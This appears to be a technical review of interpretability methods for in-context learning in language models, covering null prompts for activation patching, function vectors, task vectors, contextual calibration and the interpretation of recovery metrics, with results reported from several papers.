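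The match also gets worse where the instruction is predictable, because the noise may have no continuation as probable as the instruction's next token. Suppose "city" has a probability of 0.6 after "capital", a log-probability of −0.5, while the most likely continuation of the noise so far has a probability of only 0.05, or −3.0. The tolerance then has to widen from 0.1 to 2.5 before any token qualifies, so the sequences that Davidson and colleagues call "equiprobable" are only approximately so.

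A more basic objection is that the procedure scores the text on its own, before the query appears, while the text's effect in the experiment depends on how it relates to what follows. "Map a country to its capital city" makes "Egypt" a more expected query, but text about cabbages or Grace Dent does not. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024), which aims to correct biased answers, offers a measure that takes the continuation into account. It had GPT-4 write meaningless inputs and lists a next-sentence probability for each, which measures how well the answer template "It is about …" follows the input. "This is an example sentence." scores 0.9996, "123abc" scores 0.0267 and a row of slashes scores 0.0008. All three are supposed to have no content, but they differ greatly in how naturally an answer can follow. An experimenter could screen null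 instructions in a similar way.

The sampled tokens and selected passages can also differ between models, because the probabilities come from each model. A comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore involve different null texts as well as different weights. Using 25 prompts per task should average out some of this variation.

Probability therefore seems a reasonable way to choose among coherent texts, such as encyclopedia passages or other instructions, but a poor way to generate a text from scratch. Sampled tokens are still useful as an extreme condition if their results are reported separately.

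Several recent papers avoid the matching problem by changing less of the prompt. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. It replaces the residual stream at selected positions of one prompt with values from the other, layer by layer, and counts how often the model's answer flips. A negative control checks for flips caused by token position, general attention patterns or activation size rather than the instruction's content.

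*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) keeps the demonstrations' outputs and replaces their inputs. The informative antonym prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →" becomes "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", where the right answer is still "Dirty". This keeps the outputs in their original order and, unlike a random permutation, does not routinely leave correct pairs. But it also changes the kind of input, here from adjectives to nouns, so a head that tracks the kind of input could also get a high causal score.

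A donor prompt can also serve as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a "shuffled-token donor", which has the same rule and number of demonstrations as the ordinary donor but entirely different tokens. Despite its name, it is almost the reverse of a shuffled-label prompt, which keeps the words but breaks the rule. If patching from this donor still restores the answer, the heads must carry something that doesn't depend on the specific words. The paper also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and attributes the effect to its circuit only when the ordinary donor outperforms both controls.

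*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) patches heads from prompts with instructions or examples into zero-shot prompts, which do not describe the task. This avoids having to design a null instruction, but the donor and recipient prompts then differ in length.

### Uninformative demonstrations with pictures

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, need another construction. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on relations between objects in a picture. Each prompt had four demonstrations and a query. Each demonstration had an image, the name of a reference object after "Q:" and the name of another object after "A:". In an informative prompt for "above", the second object was always above the reference object.

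Fu and colleagues used synthetic images of six objects: a reference object near the center, one object each above, below, left and right of it, and a distractor farther away. To make the context uninformative, they paired the reference object with a randomly chosen object that was not in the target relation to it. They also used each of the four relations exactly once across the four demonstrations, so that the prompt would not favor any of them.

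These two rules conflict as written. If each of the four relations appears once, one demonstration shows the target relation and is therefore correct. If no demonstration may show the target relation, only three relations are left for four demonstrations.

For a null prompt, showing each relation once is better than excluding the target relation. If the target is "above" and the prompt excludes it, the model could learn from the context that the answer is not the object above. Showing each relation once gives "above" as much support as the alternatives. Fu and colleagues also used photographs, with seven spatial relations and five that describe actions such as holding and riding. Four demonstrations cannot show each of these relations once, so the rule would have to change for the photographs.

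Pictures also change what counts as a wrong demonstration. "Italy → Havana" is false as a statement about capitals, but any object directly to the left of the reference object is a true example of "left of". The visual null prompt consists of true demonstrations that are inconsistent with each other. It still shows that the answer is an object in the picture, usually one next to the reference object.

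The informative prompts may have conveyed little of the task, which a carefully balanced null prompt cannot make up for. On the synthetic images, Qwen3-VL answered 26.8 percent of queries correctly with four good demonstrations, up from 19.5 percent with none. Picking at random among the four neighboring objects would give 25 percent. OpenFlamingo reached only 9.7 percent. Fu and colleagues averaged activations over all the prompts for a relation, including the many that the model got wrong, whereas Todd and colleagues kept only those it got right. The resulting function vectors still carried some useful information. On pictures of new objects, they gave Qwen3-VL 23.3 percent accuracy without demonstrations, against 21.3 percent for ordinary in-context learning.

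### Content-free inputs answer a different question

Before inputs with no content were used in patching, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) used them to correct the biases that a prompt creates. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the demonstrations or came late in the prompt, and to favor words common in its training data. In one case, the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, and the model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews "Negative".

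Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by leaving the demonstrations in place and putting "N/A" where the query would go. After one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent for "N/A", although an input without content should ideally get 50. They then divided the probability of each answer by its content-free value:

score(y) = P(y | demonstrations, query) / P(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

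Contextual calibration divides each answer's probability by its probability on the null prompt and chooses the answer with the highest score. If the null prompt gives 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative", and a real review gives 0.60 and 0.40, the scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

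Calibration and patching hold opposite parts of the prompt constant.

| | Null input for calibration | Null prompt for patching |
|---|---|---|
| What stays | The instruction or demonstrations | The query |
| What changes | The query | The instruction or demonstrations |
| Example | "Map a country to its capital city", then "N/A" | "Critic Grace Dent has", then "Egypt" |
| What the experimenter measures | Which capitals the model favors when no country is given | How much a patched head raises the probability of "Cairo" |

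"N/A" would not work as the query in an ordinary patching experiment, because computing the CIE requires a correct answer and "N/A" has no capital. Contextual calibration estimates the bias of the context, which a null instruction would remove.

Researchers can also check a calibration input in a way that is not available for a null prompt. A good content-free input improves accuracy on labelled data. Zhao and colleagues compared several on film reviews, with one demonstration, and on news topics, with none:

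| Content-free input | Film reviews, accuracy (%) | News topics, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Every input helped, and gibberish did about as well as anything else. The table shows that gibberish gives a usable estimate of the bias in the output, but not that it makes a good null instruction. A patching experiment needs a null prompt whose internal activations differ from those of the informative prompts in the right respects. There are no known correct values for a head's importance, so an experimenter cannot test which null prompt ranks the heads most accurately.

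Later work found that even "N/A" is not content-free in some templates. *Batch Calibration* (2023) examined a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both fields, the model leaned towards saying that the sentence answers the question, perhaps because the two texts are identical. Filling the fields with randomly sampled words, such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?", also failed on this task. Content-free inputs are still used for comparison, for example in *RBCorr* (2026), which tests a newer correction for response bias against contextual calibration.

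The two kinds of null input could be useful together. If an experimenter inserts a head's country-capital mean into a prompt whose query is "N/A", any capital that becomes more probable does so without a country in the query. Comparing this result with the head's effect when the query is "Egypt" would help distinguish a head that promotes capitals in general from one that helps the model find the right capital for the query.

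## What changes when the null prompt has no demonstrations?

A zero-shot prompt omits the demonstrations. In the template used by Todd and colleagues, it contains only "Q: France", a line break and "A:". A shuffled-label prompt instead replaces the informative prompt's correct pairs with incorrect ones, and a null instruction replaces them with irrelevant text.

Dropping the demonstrations removes the pairing of inputs with outputs, as shuffling does. It also removes the set of outputs, the ten examples of the format, and the token positions the demonstrations occupied, which make up most of the prompt. If each word is one token, a demonstration in this template takes about eight tokens, so the model answers after about 86 tokens in a shuffled-label prompt and about six in a zero-shot prompt.

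A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so removing the demonstrations shifts all of the weight to the few tokens that remain. Almost any head that reads from the demonstrations will therefore produce a different output on an informative prompt than on a zero-shot one, whatever information it collects. Even a head that registers only the set of outputs in the demonstrations could score highly. The zero-shot contrast can measure what demonstrations contribute altogether, but it cannot isolate the heads that carry the rule.

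### Accuracy before and after adding the function vector

Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors on both kinds of null prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
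| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector raises GPT-J's accuracy by almost the same amount on shuffled prompts (51.7 points) and zero-shot prompts (52.0 points). But the test includes only queries that the model answers correctly with ten good demonstrations, so full recovery would be 100 percent accuracy. The vector closes 85 percent of the gap to full recovery on shuffled prompts and 55 percent on zero-shot prompts. In Llama 2, it closes 93 and 82 percent.

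The shuffled prompt is probably the easier test because it already shows the model what an answer looks like, so the vector has to supply only the rule. Todd and colleagues also selected the heads using this kind of prompt. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors from demonstrations and from instructions each did worse on the prompt usually used for the other, and they give this way of selecting heads as one reason.

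The choice of null prompt can change how effective a vector appears. On shuffled prompts, the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream raised accuracy from 39.1 to 79.5 percent, which is 78 percent of the function vector's gain. On zero-shot prompts, it produced only 8 percent of the function vector's gain. An experimenter would therefore conclude from shuffled prompts alone that selecting heads is a modest refinement, but from zero-shot prompts alone that it is essential.

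However, the low zero-shot figure for the average, 9.5 percent, is partly due to the choice of layer. It comes from adding the average at layer 9, whereas adding it at layer 12 gave 24.3 percent on antonyms.

The gap between the two prompts also appears in averages over 20 other templates, which used delimiters such as "x:" and "f(x):". GPT-J averaged 32.3 percent on shuffled prompts and 6.2 percent on zero-shot ones. Adding the vector raised these averages to 76.2 and 40.0 percent.

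### Why another set of tasks gives a much smaller gap

Davidson and colleagues report accuracy without any intervention for 12 models on 50 tasks. These are six of the models, again in percent.

| Model | Ten correct demonstrations | Shuffled labels | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1 | 19.9 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.6 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
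| Llama-2-7b-chat | 80.4 | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.9 | 17.1 | 16.9 |

Across all 12 models, prompts with shuffled labels average 16.8 percent and zero-shot prompts average 13.3 percent, a gap of 3.4 points before rounding. In the table from Todd and colleagues, the gap ranges from 26 to 44 points. In the smallest Llama model, shuffled demonstrations do worse than no demonstrations.

One difference is the filter on queries. Davidson and colleagues apparently did not use one for this comparison, since filtering would make the first column 100. Filtering removes queries that the model gets wrong even with good demonstrations, which raises accuracy on both null prompts, but not by very much. Llama-3.1-8B answers 82.1 percent of queries correctly with demonstrations and 19.9 percent with shuffled labels. Even if the filter kept every query that the model answers correctly with shuffled labels,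 its accuracy on the remaining queries, pooled across tasks, would be 19.9/0.821, or about 24 percent, still well below the 39 percent of GPT-J, a weaker model.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the rest. The six tasks that Todd and colleagues averaged over are antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English-French translation, past tenses and plurals. In most of these, the model can infer the task from the outputs alone.

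By contrast, 24 of the 50 tasks in the other collection ask the model to select a word from a list of three or five. Shuffling does more damage there. In "apple, chair, dog → violin", the output comes from another list, so the demonstration no longer shows that the answer is one of the listed words. (If all the outputs are fruits, the model could still guess that it should pick the fruit.)

Some list tasks are also easy without demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA a list such as "a,b,c" followed by an arrow. The model scored 96 percent on naming the first letter and 2 percent on naming the last. The prompt doesn't indicate which letter to choose, but the model's default is the right answer to the first-letter task. Two of the 50 tasks ask for the first item of a list. If a model scored 96 percent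 on both, they would add almost 4 points to its zero-shot average.

Davidson and colleagues also left out six classification tasks, such as sentiment, because short instructions often did not specify the form of the answer. Shuffled prompts show the permitted labels and keep many correct pairs, so they would probably have done much better than zero-shot prompts on these tasks. The six tasks in the other table don't include any of these either, so leaving them out narrows the gap in the larger collection but doesn't explain why the two tables differ.

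The ground-truth label effect ratio is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels. On the six tasks, it is (100 − 39.1)/(100 − 5.5) = 0.64 for GPT-J and 0.52 for Llama 2. On the 50 tasks, it is (82.1 − 19.9)/(82.1 − 12.8) = 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. A patching experiment with shuffled prompts therefore leaves out between a third and a half of the accuracy gain from the demonstrations on the six tasks, and about a tenth on the 50 tasks.

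The two null prompts can put a model in different states even when its accuracy on them is similar. A typical error on a shuffled country-capital prompt would be the wrong capital, whereas on a zero-shot prompt the model may begin a sentence about the country. Davidson and colleagues compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning lowered zero-shot accuracy in all five, perhaps because tuned models tend to reply in full sentences. Accuracy on shuffled prompts rose in three pairs and fell in two. A patch can therefore raise the probability of "Paris" on the zero-shot prompt just by making the model answer in one word.

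### Patching from ten demonstrations into one or none

A zero-shot prompt also limits where an experimenter can patch. Melissa Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows this by using the same donors for recipients with one demonstration and with none.

Each demonstration in the task has two arbitrary words and a third that repeats either the first ("cup, tree, cup", the ABA rule) or the second ("cup, tree, tree", the ABB rule). The query gives two words, and the model must supply the third. Gemma 2-2B, the smallest of the three models in the study, gets 17 percent of ABA queries right with one demonstration and about 99 percent with ten.

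Wessel used contrasting pairs of prompts to select three groups of heads that appear to perform the task. Abstraction heads write at the third word of each demonstration and encode which earlier word it repeats. Induction heads write at the end of the prompt and carry the rule to the query. Retrieval heads, also at the end of the prompt, retrieve the word that the rule requires.

Wessel recorded these heads' outputs on prompts with ten demonstrations (the donors) and inserted them into 200 shorter prompts per rule (the recipients). One-shot recipients contained the donor's last demonstration, while zero-shot recipients contained only the query. These are Gemma's accuracies on ABA, in percent.

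| Heads replaced | Recipient with one demonstration | Zero-shot recipient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Abstraction | 19.5 | cannot be tested |
| Induction | 70.5 | 31.0 |
| Induction, from a donor with entirely different words | 54.0 | 23.0 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 17.5 |
| All available groups | 87.5 | 56.0 |
| The same number of random heads | 9.0 | 0.5 |

With no demonstration in the prompt, the model almost never follows the rule, but replacing 16 of its 208 heads makes it do so more than half the time. Replacing random heads outside the three groups has no such effect, so the result depends on which heads Wessel chose. Given the same two-word prompt, the model also produces the first word if the donor's rule was ABA and the second if it was ABB.

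Not all of the 56 percent is evidence that the heads carry a rule. The main zero-shot donor ends with the same query as the recipient, so its retrieval heads may already hold the answer. Wessel points out that the retrieval heads alone restore only 17.5 percent, so copied answers can't be the whole explanation, though they could still be part of it. The unmatched donor, which uses different words, is a stricter test because its answer would be wrong in the recipient. It still raises accuracy from 1 to 23 percent, which is the clearest sign of an abstract rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, the matched and unmatched donors did about equally well, but in Qwen 3-4B, on the same rule, the unmatched donor raised accuracy only from 0 to 1 percent.

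The abstraction heads have no zero-shot result because a patch replaces a head's output at a particular position, and the zero-shot prompt lacks the position needed. The stored output comes from the third word of the tenth demonstration, near the end of a 64-token prompt. The zero-shot prompt has only four tokens and no demonstration with a third word to patch. The full results list abstraction heads at exactly the untreated accuracy for zero-shot prompts, which could be misread as a finding that they have no effect. When the recipient prompt had one demonstration, the same test raised accuracy on ABA from 59.5 to 82 percent in Llama and from 27 to 57 percent in Qwen.

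This limit applies to any head that acts while the model processes the demonstrations, such as one that marks an input and output as a matching pair. Such a head can affect a zero-shot recipient only through the stored outputs of later heads, which already reflect its influence. A shuffled-label prompt of the same length keeps the demonstration positions, so an experimenter can patch these heads there. Todd and colleagues' procedure would still miss them, because it replaces outputs only at the last token.

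In a separate test in the same paper, Wessel added a function vector made from 29 heads to Gemma's residual stream at layer 12 on zero-shot prompts. This raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB. Random vectors of the same length gave at most 0.5 percent, so adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction is not enough. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, ABA accuracy dropped to 13 percent, which suggests that the vector supplies the rule and that these heads are still needed to find the word.

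But Wessel got the 86 percent by multiplying the vector by 25. Unscaled, the vector gave 2 percent on ABA. It gave 55 percent when multiplied by 10 and 21.5 percent when multiplied by 100. The 86 percent therefore shows that this direction can trigger the rule, but it doesn't show that the heads produce a signal that strong in an ordinary run.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

Hendel and colleagues make no selection of heads. They move the entire residual stream of one token into a zero-shot prompt, in four steps.

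1. The model reads demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →".

2. The experimenter stores the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector, written θ.

3. The model reads only the real query, "Corn →". After layer L, the experimenter replaces the residual stream at the arrow with θ.

4. The remaining layers continue from there. A correct result is "Yellow".

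The first prompt uses a dummy query and never mentions corn, so the vector does not contain the answer. The short recipient prompt has no demonstrations, so the later layers cannot attend to them and can obtain the query only by attending to "Corn". The experimenter tests different values of L on separate data and uses the best one, which falls in the middle layers.

Replacing the state at the arrow erases everything the model had computed there up to layer L, so, as Hendel and colleagues note, this token could be anything. The null prompt then influences the result only through the tokens before the arrow. Its format therefore matters less than in the tests by Todd and colleagues, which add a vector to the model's own zero-shot state instead of replacing it.

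The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the method kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the model reaches with demonstrations, while the untreated zero-shot prompt gave 10 to 20 percent. Results varied a good deal around these averages, as these results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA show.

| Task | Zero-shot | With task vector | With demonstrations |
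|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Lower case | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| First letter of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last letter of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The country-to-capital task is a convincing case because the starting accuracy is low and the recovery is nearly complete. Naming the first letter of a list is a poor test because the model's starting accuracy was already 77 percent.

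Even the bare arrow may indicate something about the task. Without demonstrations, GPT-J gave the antonym after the arrow 43 percent of the time. With the "Q:" and "A:" template of Todd and colleagues, it averaged 5.5 percent over six tasks, including antonyms, so it scored at most 33 percent on antonyms. The template may account for part of the difference, though the word lists also differ.

Moving the whole state works much better here than the layer average did for Todd and colleagues, although both contain the full residual stream. However, Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead of adding to it, tuned the layer for each model, and used a single prompt instead of an average. Adding one hidden state to another may also produce a mixture that later layers handle badly. The 9.5 percent result is therefore weak evidence that a whole hidden state lacks task information.

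In another test, Hendel and colleagues kept one task's demonstrations in the recipient prompt and inserted another task's vector. When the demonstrations showed how to return the last item of a list and the vector was for returning the first, the model returned the first item 78 percent of the time. In the other two pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77 and 95 percent of the time. The inserted vector can therefore override demonstrations that later layers could still attend to.

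These results show that one vector can be enough to select a task, but not what that vector contains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. If so, the vector depends on the particular examples in the prompt as well as on the rule they share.

### What does restored accuracy prove?

By the usual standard, stated in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), inserting the vector should give clearly better accuracy than the zero-shot prompt and come close to the accuracy with demonstrations. A vector may meet this standard by encoding a different function that gives the same answers on the test queries.

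Some outputs in Todd and colleagues' paper hint at this. With the English-French vector added, GPT-J completed a sentence about the word "link" with "lien", the correct translation, and then kept writing in French. The vector evidently carries something broader than "translate this word", perhaps "switch to French". A test that scores only the first word cannot distinguish the two.

In a 2026 blog post, experimenters claim a much more serious failure, based on a small experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. They used 12 tasks, each of which shifts a month forward by a fixed number k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, for example, the correct answer for "March" is "June". They used Todd and colleagues' method to build function vectors from six sets of demonstrations. Some sets drew on all 12 months, and others on only four, six or nine.

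The vectors passed three common checks. First, the model could do the tasks when given demonstrations. Second, the vectors were stable. When the experimenters built each one twice, from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Third, adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts clearly improved accuracy. Even for the worst set, average accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

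The experimenters then looked at which month the model produced. They computed a margin for the nine shifts from 2 to 10, defined as the share of correct answers minus the share of answers that were the month just before or after the query. A vector scores +1 if the model always answers correctly and −1 if it always answers with a neighboring month.

| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Accuracy from demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin |
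|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

In the last set, 95 percent of the answers were neighboring months, regardless of k. None of the 672 tested combinations of layer and strength gave any of the failing vectors a positive margin.

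Such vectors can triple the average accuracy. Without a vector, the model repeats the query month, which is right only when k is 0, or in 1/12 (about 0.08) of cases. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 lead to the right month and the other nine never do, accuracy is 3/12 = 0.25, almost exactly the reported value. The improvement over the null prompt is real, but it comes from the three shifts whose answers are the query month or one of its neighbors.

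The experimenters attribute the failures to the small number of different months in each prompt. They argue that fewer months made the tasks easier to do from demonstrations, so the first check favored prompts that produced bad vectors. This is plausible but not established, because all four failing sets consisted of consecutive months and the two successful sets did not. The failures could therefore come from using consecutive months rather than from using few months. Testing four months spread over the year would distinguish the two explanations.

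The evidence also comes from one model and one family of tasks. Vectors made with Hendel and colleagues' method had negative margins for every set, including the one with all 12 months, so the comparison between sets provides no evidence about that method.

Whatever the cause, an experimenter can name the most likely rival function in advance and score only the queries on which the two functions give different answers. For the country-capital task, one rival is "name the largest city". Both functions give "Paris" for France, so restored accuracy on that query supports them equally. Australia is a query to score, because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney.

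## What does a mean activation stand for?

Todd and colleagues average a head's output over informative prompts for one task and insert this task-conditioned mean to supply the task. In an ablation, the experimenter inserts a mean for the opposite purpose, using an average over a reference set to remove a component's contribution.

The task-conditioned mean is harder to interpret than its name suggests. It includes information about things other than the task, such as the template, and averaging removes some information that was present in every run.

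### The parts of a head's output

To see what averaging does, suppose that a head's output on prompt p is a sum of four parts:

a(p) = f + t + q + e

Here f is the head's response to the format, t its response to the task, q its response to the particular query, and e everything else, such as the choice of demonstrations. Averaging over many prompts that share a template and a task leaves f and t unchanged. The q and e terms vary across prompts and largely cancel out, so the mean is roughly f + t.

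Suppose the output has only two numbers. The first represents how strongly the prompt calls for a capital. The second represents the query, and higher values favor "Paris" while lower values favor "Tokyo". The template contributes (1, 1), correct country-capital demonstrations add (2, 0), the query "France" adds (0, 1), and the query "Japan" adds (0, −1). If half the informative prompts ask about France and half about Japan, the task-conditioned mean is (3, 1).

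The recipient is a shuffled-label prompt that asks about France. The head's own output on this prompt is (1, 2). Suppose each unit of the first number raises the log-odds of "Paris" by 0.5, each unit of the second raises them by 0.8, and "Paris" starts at a probability of 0.20.

| Source of the inserted output | Value | Change from (1, 2) | Change in log-odds of "Paris" | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
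| Informative prompt about France | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | +1.0 | +0.20 |
| Task-conditioned mean | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | +0.2 | +0.03 |
| Informative prompt about Japan | (3, 0) | (2, −2) | −0.6 | −0.08 |

The mean supplies the task part, which adds 1.0, but it also erases the head's information about France, which subtracts 0.8. The CIE reflects only the net effect. Testing more queries doesn't help, because the mean erases useful information each time. In a prompt about Japan, it raises the second number from 0 to 1, which works against "Tokyo". A head can therefore carry the task and still score close to zero. The CIE is too high if the head's own output was harmful, as with the heads that copy wrong labels from shuffled prompts, because the mean also removes that harm.

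An experimenter could separate the two effects by also averaging the head's output over shuffled prompts, which gives (1, 1) in this example. Inserting that mean into the France prompt only erases information, and lowers the log-odds by 0.8. The difference between the two means, (2, 0), is the task part alone. Adding this difference to the head's own output gives (3, 2), the same as its output on the informative prompt about France.

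Real activations may not be simple sums like this. A head might produce a signal for "Paris" only when the demonstrations show capitals and the query is France. That signal depends on the combination, so it belongs to neither t nor q.

Todd and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this. They gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and built function vectors for three tasks: copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first item. They then combined them to get a vector for the capital of the last item:

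last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

If each function vector were a sum of a part for the position, a part for the operation and a shared format part, this equation would hold exactly. On the last-capital task, the combined vector reached 60 percent accuracy without demonstrations, compared with 15 percent for a vector built directly from last-capital prompts and 32 percent for the model with ten demonstrations. For translating the last item into French, the combined vector reached 6 percent, compared with 16 percent for the direct vector and 45 percent with demonstrations. Additivity is therefore a useful approximation for some tasks and a poor one for others. Even the capitals result does not cleanly confirm it, because if the equation held exactly, the combined and direct vectors would be equal and would have the same accuracy.

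### Which runs enter the mean

Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes the task part larger. Suppose the first number's task part is 2 in successful runs and 0.5 in failed ones, and the model succeeds 60 percent of the time. The task part then averages 1.4 over all runs and 2 over successful runs.

The filter also changes the mix of queries. A model presumably gets well-known capitals right more often than obscure ones, so averaging over the remaining prompts may not cancel out the query-specific parts and may leave a bias towards familiar places. When Todd and colleagues decoded the country-capital vector into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. These could be a remnant of the answers in the averaged prompts, but they are also the capitals named most often in text.

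A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model learned anything from the demonstrations. Some runs pass the filter because the model would have given the same answer without them.

The template remains in the mean because every averaged prompt shares it. Using 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would reduce the noise but not f. Only averaging over several templates would reduce f, and only for the features in which the templates differ.

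Whether this matters depends on the intervention. A head's output on a shuffled prompt with the same template already contains f, so f has no effect on the CIE. Adding a function vector to a zero-shot prompt leaves the model's response to the template in place, so the vector adds a second copy.

This second copy doesn't seem to tie the vector to its template. Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's antonym vector to ordinary sentences and checked whether the right antonym appeared in the next five tokens. For sentences beginning "The word "x", means", where x is the test word, the vector raised the share of correct answers from 1.5 to 55.2 percent. The share rose from 2.4 to 52.7 percent even for "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which calls for a synonym. The test is lenient, because the antonym can appear anywhere in the five tokens and the vector was added at every generated token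 as well as the last prompt token. Still, the task part clearly works without the "Q:" and "A:" used during extraction.

### One paired donor or an average

An experimenter can keep the query information by using paired patching (the first row of the table above), in which each recipient has its own donor with the same query and different demonstrations. But the donor's later heads may already hold the answer, as in Wessel's test with matched queries. A mean over many queries with different answers largely avoids this problem.

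Liu compared the two methods directly, using prompts whose eight demonstrations all carry the label "cat", which makes models fail to recognize a dog. The donor was a prompt with the same query and correct, balanced labels. In Pythia-1B, a model with 16 layers, Liu replaced the attention output of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last token and measured recovery:

recovery = (P patched − P recipient) / (P donor − P recipient)

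where P is the probability of "dog". Paired patching raised it from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the donor's 0.443. Liu reports a recovery of 98.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 84 to 112. (The three averages give 97 percent, so Liu probably computed the ratio for each item before averaging.)

For the comparison, Liu inserted a leave-one-out mean, the average activation across the donor runs for all other items, and recovery was 108.1 percent. The difference of 9.7 percentage points is statistically clear when measured item by item, and Liu interprets it as a small upward bias in mean patching.

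This is the reverse of the France and Japan example, where the mean had the smaller effect, and the difference is probably because the correct answer here was always the same. Liu scores the probability of "dog" on descriptions of dogs, so if the mean covers only such items, their query parts all raise that probability and do not cancel out. The mean can then supply the answer itself, with less noise than a single donor. The 9.7 points therefore shouldn't serve as a general correction. In a task like country-capital, where every query has a different answer, the bias could easily be downward. The paired result has the same weakness, since its donor also raises the probability of "dog". A donor whose answer is "cat" would better test whether these layers carry the mapping from descriptions to labels, just as donors with different words were a better test in Wessel's study.

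Liu also patched all 560 possible sets of three layers to check that the chosen set was special. The average recovery was 18 percent, and only 1.4 percent of the sets exceeded 80 percent. Layers 7, 8 and 11 came first with 125.4 percent, followed by layers 7, 10 and 11 with 113.5. All of the top ten sets included layer 7. This is good evidence that the effect is concentrated in a few layers, but the sets are ranked by highest recovery, even above 100 percent. If the aim is to reproduce the donor's behavior, the first set is worse than the second because it overshoots by more.

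Recovery for the same three layers was 98.4 percent in the main test and 113.5 percent in this one, a larger gap than the one between paired and mean patching. Liu apparently used fewer random orderings of the demonstrations for the enumeration. In tests on held-out orderings, their recovery ranged from 95 to 117 percent.

Recovery rises unevenly as heads are added. The best head alone recovered 16.7 percent, the best two 39.1 percent, the best four 87.6 percent and the best eight 129.8 percent, so four of Pythia's 128 heads are nearly sufficient. But when Liu disabled heads by setting their output to zero, the model still gave "dog" a probability near zero, and accuracy with correct labels fell. Liu concludes that the heads suffice to restore the answer but are not needed for the failure, because other heads also produce it.

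That conclusion needs some care, because the two tests may not have used the same heads. In the results, Liu describes the disabled heads as those that write most directly in favor of "cat" and names two, only one of which is among the four heads in the sufficiency test. In the discussion, however, Liu refers to disabling those four.

Liu's work is a single-author preprint, and its patching covers only two models, each with about a billion parameters. In one of them, Llama-3.2-1B, the best three layers recovered only 42 percent, and it took five layers to reach 89 percent.

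### Function vectors for single prompts

A mean over 100 prompts can't show how any one of them conveyed the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate function vector for each prompt:

v(p) = the sum of a(h,p) over the chosen heads h

Averaging v(p) over a task's prompts gives the function vector of Todd and colleagues. Wang and colleagues then split v(p) into contributions from individual demonstrations.

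1. They ran the prompt while allowing the last token to attend only to the query and demonstration i, and recorded the resulting vector v(p,i).

2. They repeated this for each of the n demonstrations.

3. They looked for weights w(1) to w(n) that best satisfy

   v(p) ≈ w(1)·v(p,1) + w(2)·v(p,2) + … + w(n)·v(p,n)

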